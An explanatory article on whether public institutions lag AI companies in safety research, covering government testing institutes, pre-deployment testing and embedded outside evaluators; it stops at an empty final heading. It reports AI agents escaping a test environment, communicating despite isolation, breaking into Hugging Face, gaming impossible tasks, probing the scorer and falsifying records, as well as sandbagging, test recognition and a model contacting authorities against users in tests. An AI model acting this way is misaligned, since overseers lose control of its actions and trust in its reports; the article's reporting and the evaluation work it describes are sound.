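# Scientists, Public Institutions and the Claim That Government Lags Behind Technology Companies in AI Safety Research

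## The claim and the institutions it concerns

Many scientists, officials and journalists say that governments and public research bodies are slower than private companies to build the capacity to study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The nearest equivalent for AI models is a small centre in the Commerce Department. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, though NIST, the standards agency that houses it, still issues guidance in its name. The centre gets access to an American company's unreleased model only if the company agrees to share it.

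AI safety research is the study of whether AI systems behave as intended, what harm they could do, and how to prevent it. It ranges from measuring whether a chatbot can help a novice plan a cyberattack to tracing which parts of a model produce a given answer. Companies do this research, and so do public institutions, which here means government and intergovernmental bodies and publicly funded research organisations, including most universities. Non-governmental organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models or audit the companies that make them.

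Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments settled on roughly this meaning in a 2023 declaration, which describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). The frontier therefore moves with every major release, and an institution that understood last year's models well may know little about this year's.

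### How a pre-deployment test works

Much of the argument concerns pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. The government institutes in Britain and the United States began without regulatory powers, so they must negotiate with a company for model access, meaning whatever an outsider may see or use, from the public product to unreleased versions and internal records. This access is often narrow. Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), found outside testers sharing a single connection to a model, with a cap on their usage.

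The testers then work out the steps by which someone could use the model to do harm ("threat modelling") and write tasks that correspond to those steps. By May 2024, Araujo and colleagues report, the British institute was checking whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out long sequences of actions in ways that people would struggle to control. It was also checking whether users could get round the safeguards.

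*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the common forms of measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and try to get harmful behaviour from the model. An uplift study measures what the model adds by comparing people who attempt a task with its help against people who have, say, only the internet. Testers may also connect the model to extra software, or "scaffolding", since a model with tools can do things that a chatbot without them cannot.

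Test results are hard to interpret. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. It may also mean that the model performed below its true level, which researchers have seen in experiments and call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. The testers send their findings to the company, which decides whether to add safeguards, delay the model or release it. In 2025, for example, several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

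Some testers told Axios that they now get days for this work, where they once had weeks. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that checking a model at release is too late anyway, because a capable model can do damage during training or internal testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

### Three meanings of "lag"

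An institution can lag behind the companies in resources, knowledge or authority. Resources include money, skilled staff and compute (the computing power needed to train, run or study models). Authority here means the power to act on what the institution knows, for instance by demanding to see a model or stopping its release.

Limited resources explain part of the shortfall in knowledge. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few people outside the companies can repeat the work to check it. But more money would not supply all the missing information. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, and that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. The companies keep much of this to themselves, in some cases for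 legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property. A government would need a company's consent, or a law, to read those records. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also emphasized that AI expertise sits largely in private companies, which leaves policymakers and the public with gaps in their information.

Government can lag in different ways, as two European bodies show. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff and what it describes as priority access to top models. It is well informed by the standards of public bodies, but it is a research organisation inside a government department and has no regulatory power to forbid a release. The European Union's AI Office had the legal task of enforcing the EU's AI Act, but in 2024 it lacked key experts. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 survey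 by the think tank CFG, reported that the office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist more than 100 days after its launch. Saying that "government lags" would be true of both bodies but would not help anyone decide what to fix, because Britain's institute was behind in authority and the AI Office in expertise.

Limited authority can also be deliberate. Araujo and colleagues argue that the early institutes gained from having no regulatory powers because they stayed small, expert and fairly free of bureaucracy and political fights. They also think that government status gave the institutes informal leverage, since a company that doesn't grant access voluntarily may be forced to later. That leverage is hard to measure and depends on companies believing that a law might come. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, described to Axios how outside testers without such backing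 must deal with companies: "you have to stay on their good side."

Prominent statements of the claim often don't specify who is behind whom. When the 2026 international report came out, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, spoke in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* of a gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards". A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *AI systems are getting more powerful* (2026), likewise says that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. Both compare the technology with everyone's efforts, including the companies'. In the report itself, Bengio and colleagues are more specific, writing that the speed of AI development makes it difficult for government, research and academic institutions to produce evidence about risks in time and to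 build the capacity to respond. But private evaluators also complain of short testing windows and costly compute, so some of what is described as a government failing is a gap between the developers and everyone outside them.

### The public institutions

Government testing institutes examine frontier models and research how to test them. AISI is the largest one discussed here. The American institute is the Commerce Department's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Standards bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization, write procedures for companies and testers. Their AI standards are mostly voluntary.

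Research funders pay others to do the work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for instance, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. Universities train researchers and publish openly, but their staff often lack the compute and infrastructure to study training methods as company researchers can. Science academies advise governments and review evidence. The Royal Society in London, for example, was among the reviewers of the 2026 international report.

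International scientific panels gather what is known for governments that could not gather it alone. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 report, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations, by design. The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Chatham House, a London policy institute, doubts that such international bodies can keep pace. It argues that the UN generally cannot override states on technology, lacks the necessary speed and technical capacity, and is losing money to spending cuts.

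### From "safety" to "security" and "super intelligence"

Safety evaluation began to grow quickly in industry and a few non-profit organisations in late 2022 and early 2023, and governments soon followed. Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Participating governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit, citing "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from problems in controlling AI, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues group these three institutes as a "first wave" whose work centres on testing.

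At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link such institutes, and the United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. Some members had created new bodies, while the EU and Singapore gave the role to existing institutions.

Official language then changed. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the shift through a series of meetings. The Paris summit of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit and focused on investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" there. Soon afterwards Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the US institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will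 no longer be limited by these standards," he said in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement. The network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

Kraus gives the Trump administration much of the responsibility, but not all of it. France had begun planning its summit before Trump's election in 2024. In late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models, when it had a promising AI company of its own, Mistral, to protect.

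The latest change came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The testing centre took its present name to match. The new term means whatever American law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Some agencies were still using the old term in December, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

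Both institutes still work on safety under their new names. AISI lists safeguards, alignment (making models act as people intend) and control among its research topics, though bias is no longer part of its remit. CAISI's tasks, according to NIST's page for the centre, still include testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which is close to what the British institute was testing for in 2024. CAISI has also gained duties that have little to do with safety, such as assessing the state of international competition and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A count of public safety research that relies on the word "safety" will therefore miss a good deal of it, while one that includes CAISI's whole programme will be too high.

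### The older idea behind the claim

Complaints that law trails technology long predate AI. Lawyers and ethicists often call this the "pacing problem", a phrase that the law professor Gary Marchant and colleagues used in the subtitle of their 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant saw two causes: much law is written as if technology stood still, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that might update it have become slower.

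AI is an extreme case on the first count. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. They give the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, on the assumption that more training compute means a more capable and riskier model. Developers have since found that they can also raise a model's capability by using more compute when it answers questions, so a threshold that counts only training compute may miss a model it was meant to catch.

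The British scholar David Collingridge had described a deeper difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. He argued that decision-makers should favour choices they can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than rely on better forecasting.

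Bengio and colleagues describe nearly the same choice as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for firm evidence. This account supports a call for faster public research, since earlier evidence would make the choice easier, but it does not by itself show that companies are ahead. The ignorance in Collingridge's early period extends to AI developers, who cannot always predict what a new model will do or give robust, quantified assurances that it will avoid a particular harm. Public inspectors with access to a company's internal test results would know what the company knows, but that might still be too little to predict how its next model will behave.

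## The view that governments and universities are behind and must catch up

In September 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, told The New York Times that "there are no adults in this room." Its article, "As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind" (27 September), drew on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the article's conclusion that the gap between AI and policymaking is one of the widest ever for a technology, partly because governments have limited technical know-how. A British member of Parliament told the newspaper that governments think in years, not weeks or months.

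Mary Ellen Callahan, who formerly led the US Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, thinks the American government is losing capacity it once had. Callahan's commentary for Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), calls for "rebuilding the government's expertise" as part of any collective action on AI. Cuts have already affected agencies that only use the technology. Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026) quotes an IT official at the Department of Agriculture who said that staff losses made it "untenable" to keep a human checking AI systems.

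The view has supporters who agree on little else. The conservative America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* warns that the government may fall too far behind to play "its essential role in winning the AI race", and calls for faster hiring of technical experts. Dean Ball, a frequent critic of AI regulation who later worked in the White House science office, asked in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* whether the federal government should cultivate expertise in the dangers of frontier models, and answered "Obviously." Rosman (2026), in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, wants South Africa to build its own independent capacity to evaluate and study AI. Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, quotes UN secretary-general António Guterres's warning of "an extraordinary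 transfer of power away from governments" to a few corporations and individuals.

University researchers disagree about what catching up would mean. Klyman, Bao and colleagues at Stanford (2024) complained in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that no university could build a frontier system to match industry's. They want universities back at the frontier, with more public money, large shared teams like those in particle physics, and new government-backed institutions. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, agree that universities are behind but think they cannot catch up with industry in building frontier systems and should not try. They want universities to judge the quality of research, keep it reproducible and act as a counterweight to private interests. This more modest role is nearly enough for safety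 research, because researchers can test a system without building one. It still requires people who understand the inner workings of frontier models, and most of them work for the companies.

### The argument

The fullest case for the American government comes from Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They call AI risk "a public problem in private hands", because the government has the duty to protect national security while the companies have the technical knowledge. Together with the economic arguments that others make, their case comes to this:

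1. Safety knowledge is a public good, so companies will produce too little of it.
2. Companies have a financial interest in what safety research finds.
3. A state cannot regulate what it cannot measure.
4. The state therefore needs researchers of its own.

### Do companies produce too little safety research?

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A published method for catching a deceptive model is a public good, because one company pays for the work and its rivals can use the result the next day. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory research has large upfront costs, and concludes that the two features together probably lead to an undersupply.

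Companies also do not bear all the harm their products may cause. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer has less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

This is mostly theory. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and drew on general economics and other industries instead. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) has since modeled that market mathematically, and its results only partly support the premise.

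In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency pays for the mistake. Each firm's cost per unit of output is c = a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b scales the extra cost from imperfect training, N is the effective amount of safety training data, and β determines how quickly the extra cost falls as N grows. The provider's data improves the model for every firm, while a firm's own data improves only its own version.

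The provider may spend too little on safety because it must bargain with each firm over the access fee, and so recovers only part of the value its safety work creates. The competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of a firm's reward for safety is the sales it takes from rivals when its costs are lower.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers spending on a product, whereas the public-good argument is about knowledge that anyone can use. But the model shows why companies willingly pay for some safety work. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human feedback partly for safety, and it also made chatbots much more useful to customers. The undersupply argument is more convincing for research on rare disasters, harms to non-customers, and problems that all the companies share.

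### Companies as judges of their own products

A company that studies its own model chooses what to test, what to publish and when. Egan and colleagues give the example of Google, which agreed at the Seoul summit in 2024 to report publicly on what its systems could do. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later and took three weeks to publish a brief description of the model. It published a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after the release. Sixty British parliamentarians were among those who criticized the company.

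Disclosing safety findings can also hurt a developer. Anthropic was criticised after it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists when test instructions encouraged it to take initiative. Later tests found similar behaviour in several other leading models, whose developers had avoided the bad publicity by saying nothing. Egan and colleagues also mention a developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the findings might expose it to liability or regulation.

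Anthropic did publish its result, however, so a conflict of interest doesn't make company research worthless. But outsiders cannot tell how much is missing from what companies publish, while a researcher with good access and no stake in the product could.

Government researchers have interests too. A government may want its own companies to win a race with China, or may prefer not to hear bad news before an election. Staff at the American testing centre have been reporting to the White House, which ABC News described as a concern for the centre's independence. Klyman and colleagues think universities could be "a more neutral arbiter", though they also want universities to get computing resources and datasets from industry, which would give companies some leverage over them. The conflict-of-interest argument is therefore a reason to have several groups of researchers with different funders,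 rather than to trust state laboratories more than others.

### Can a state regulate what it cannot measure?

Egan and colleagues argue that a government is unlikely to guard against dangers it can neither observe nor understand. Taken literally, this is too strong. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, and the state can require all of this without its own laboratory. Courts can also award damages after a harm occurs. Expertise is necessary to judge whether a company's framework is adequate, or to decide which test result should stop a release.

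In at least one recent case, measurement would not have helped. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the incident fell into a grey zone, according to Parekh's account of the Times article. More inspectors in Brussels could have described the incident better, but they would still have had to apply the same law.

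The argument that AI companies need government researchers is most persuasive where the relevant knowledge is secret. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, to assess whether Anthropic's models pose nuclear risks. The government knows more about this field than the companies do. A company cannot make this assessment properly alone, because it does not know which facts would most help someone build a bomb.

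### Must the researchers work for the state?

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. An undersupply of research is a reason for public funding, but the state can give that money to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls public grants essential and suggests that compulsory insurance could also push AI companies or their insurers into joint research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that the leading companies coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. That might ease the competitive pressure, but the companies would still be studying their own products.

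*Expert Survey* (2025) offers a way to divide the work. It asked specialists which research areas would improve substantially with $10 million over two years, a small sum for a government. It also identified important areas that are hard to advance, such as securing the supply chain for AI systems, and argued that these may need the large, long-term investment that usually comes only from government. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to consider whether an institution suits the work, since universities, for instance, may be well placed to study the internal mechanisms of models. It also warns that some safety research could do harm, so increasing public funding would not necessarily improve safety.

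Some work needs people inside government. Outside testers cannot freely handle classified information, and an agency with no experts of its own will struggle to tell good contractors from bad ones. Public researchers have also found problems that companies missed. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote that work with the American and British institutes had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The institutes had far fewer resources than the companies, so public bodies can contribute long before they catch up.

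### Why public bodies are slow

The delays start with money. American agencies begin planning their budgets about a year and a half before the fiscal year starts in October. An official who noticed a new danger in spring 2026 would normally have been drafting a request for money to spend from October 2027. Congress often misses the deadline and extends the previous year's spending, usually barring new projects. The testing centre's budget stayed flat for three years, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported from a House hearing in July 2026.

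That hearing took place the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science official, testified that recruitment is hard because people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government, and said that this "does require resources". Because the administration is wary of AI regulation, his testimony is good evidence that the staffing problem is real and not just a complaint from people who want more rules.

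The pay gap is wide even for similar jobs. Egan and colleagues found that the best-paid post in NIST's 2025 budget request for AI evaluation paid $164,000 a year. OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team. Federal law caps most civil-service salaries, so a bigger budget would fund more posts but wouldn't make their salaries competitive. Government can also recruit people for tours of duty, in which they accept lower pay for a while. But they take their knowledge with them when they leave, and a tester who expects to return to a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

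Hiring and security clearances are further obstacles. The America First Policy Institute describes federal hiring as "slow and bureaucratic". Work on weapons risks also requires a clearance, which can take months and is normally open only to citizens, although the field relies heavily on researchers from abroad. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* also reports that private-sector job listings are four times as likely as public ones to be related to AI.

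A new researcher who needs compute at a company asks for time on machines that the company already runs. An agency without its own machines has to write a specification, invite bids and get security approval for the system. University researchers apply for grants and wait for reviewers, often for sums that buy little computing power. Klyman and colleagues also blame academic custom. A professor with a few graduate students cannot match the pace of an industrial team, and the way universities decide tenure gives people little reason to join a large team.

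The agency can still see a model only if the company invites it to. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the American institute in 2024 and later gave it early access to their main models. In late 2025, the documents Google and xAI published with their newest models did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government, although xAI had also signed an agreement. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that a newer White House process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, but that many of its details are confidential. Outside researchers therefore cannot easily judge how much the government now sees.

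A change of government can undo efforts to build AI expertise in public agencies. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* notes that most measures in President Biden's executive order on AI directed agencies to build their expertise. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The testing centre survived, but Congress had not written it into law, so a later administration could more easily reshape or close it.

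Many of these steps have to happen in order, so the delays add up. Egan and colleagues compare these delays with how fast AI is improving. Trump ordered a national AI plan in January 2025 and received it 180 days later, which is quick for a government, but in that time the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. An ordinary federal regulation takes two to three years.

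Some of government's slowness protects people. Open bidding makes corruption harder, and public comment periods let those affected by a rule object to it. Governments can also move quickly. In 2023, Britain went from announcing a taskforce to having a testing institute in about seven months.

### The precedent of aviation

Public science has lagged in other fields and then caught up, so the present shortfall may be an ordinary stage that will pass. Aviation is a good test of this idea. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but the United States did not create a public body for aeronautical research, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), until 1915, years after European governments began funding such research. The first wind tunnel at NACA's laboratory in Virginia copied a British design that was already about ten years old.

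NACA then caught up. In the early 1920s it built a tunnel filled with compressed air, which made tests on small models a much better guide to how full-sized aircraft would fly. Later in the decade its engineers developed an engine cover that greatly reduced drag, and manufacturers adopted it. NACA also worked directly on safety, and its engineer Lewis Rodert developed a way to use heat from the engine exhaust to keep ice off wings.

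Regulation took longer. Herbert Hoover said of aviation in 1921, "This is the only industry that favors having itself regulated by government." Its leaders believed that official standards would persuade the public to fly, but several agencies and the military shared responsibility for air safety until Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, two years after a collision between airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. Egan and colleagues credit the unified system with sharply reducing the risks and allowing the industry to grow.

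This history supports the case for government action more than the case for waiting. NACA caught up because Congress founded a laboratory and funded it for decades. It took 55 years after the first flight to put safety under a single agency, and there were many fatal accidents in that time.

AI also differs from aircraft in ways that make the task harder. Egan and colleagues concede that aircraft are specialised machines whose disasters are easy to see, while AI has many uses and its risks are more varied and speculative. Investigators can examine the wreckage of a crash, but they may find no sign that a model helped to plan a cyberattack. NACA's engineers could also borrow an aeroplane to measure, and what they learned about airflow remained true of the next one. AI companies, by contrast, replace frontier models within months and keep many of the details secret.

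NACA also had wind tunnels that few manufacturers could afford, so companies came to the public laboratory for knowledge, whereas in AI the companies own the large computers. Acting early may also matter more in AI. An aviation regulator can ground a faulty aircraft, but nobody can recall the copies of a dangerous model once a company has published its weights (the numbers that make it work).

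## The view that companies and private evaluators should lead safety research

People who want companies and private evaluators to lead safety research can accept that governments are behind. They argue that the most important evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that trains it, often long before release, and that safety researchers should work where that evidence is.

### The argument from access and expertise

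Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) develops the objection to testing at release made by Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's head. While a company is still using a misaligned model only internally, the model could, for instance, tamper with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. An outsider cannot learn about these procedures by questioning the model. Apollo also notes that models tend to recognise tests.

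The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports this view. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the AI agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A government institute that only tests models shortly before release would not have tested it.

Safety research can also need a lot of compute. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, mainly to analyse records too long for people to read. OpenAI supplied this free and raised the team's usage limit tenfold. Nine OpenAI researchers explained what they had seen and how they had put the data together. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said company employees "help you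 find your blind spots."

This is a good argument for doing some of the research inside companies. It does not show that companies should choose the researchers or decide what they may publish, because a government inspector with the same access could use the same records. It also leaves open whether companies do enough with their advantages, which depends partly on how much of their compute they use for safety.

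### Self-policing and embedded evaluation

Under self-policing, a company's own staff test its models, and the company decides what to fix and what to publish. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI described how its models got out of their test environment, set out a plan for better security, and maintained that the safeguards on its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Only OpenAI had enough information to write such a report so soon, but outsiders have little means of checking it. METR thought that filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded any assessment of the safeguards.

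In embedded evaluation, outsiders do this checking from inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. He cited as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) quotes the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

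METR had run smaller trials. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In another exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's own staff had evidently not found despite their access.

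Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a company might want independent evaluators. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study that information and publish their conclusions. The public still cannot see all the evidence, but it no longer has to rely only on the company's interpretation.

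### Who gets in, and on what terms

In an embedded evaluation, the evaluator first negotiates with the company over which questions to study. The company may then vet the evaluator's staff before giving them equipment and a place to work. The staff run experiments, read internal records and interview employees. The company reviews their report and can have certain information removed before publication.

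Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started to give six METR employees this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require the removal of some sensitive information. Its stated criteria for evaluators include expertise, independence and holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

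OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and disputes, but the organisations have different tasks.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
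| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of monitoring, is at a preliminary stage |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

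Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its contract. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the compute. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a serious problem in an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the public would not learn of it.

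Apollo has its own terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". This right lets readers discount a conclusion when important evidence is missing, although they still don't see the evidence.

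In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The November agreements fall short of that, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Von Arx complained to NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

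Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but insisted that they did not fulfil Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Helping a company fix its models is useful safety research, but it gives the public less of an outside check than the other assessments do.

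### METR's account of the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the attack is the best evidence so far of what a private evaluator can contribute. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the way the instructions require. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents looked for a way to cheat on the impossible tasks.

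About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, rather than steal answers. They expected the scorer to check their records for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not built that check. The agents also experimented with falsifying their records, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

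Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did this work without payment from OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days at the company. When they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. They published on 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack.

OpenAI and METR had agreed in advance on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the main model themselves because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. The Decoder reported METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and would try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would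 work.

METR also had so much data that it had to rely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to help analyze it. In one case, the model's analysis did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific instance of the model lying but was not confident it would have noticed one.

METR disclosed in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An official investigator with a legal right to the records would have less need to worry about future invitations.

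No government body appears to have published a technical investigation of the attack. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August why the American testing centre had stopped releasing its reports. *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The complaint contains only one side's accusations, though the lawsuit may eventually bring out more evidence.

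Britain's AISI did publish an investigation of a different incident, in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test. AISI had run that test itself, whereas the records of the Hugging Face attack belonged largely to OpenAI. This suggests that a public body needs access as well as skill to investigate. In the OpenAI case, METR obtained access by agreement, and the public learned far more than it would have from the company alone.

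### What Anthropic removed

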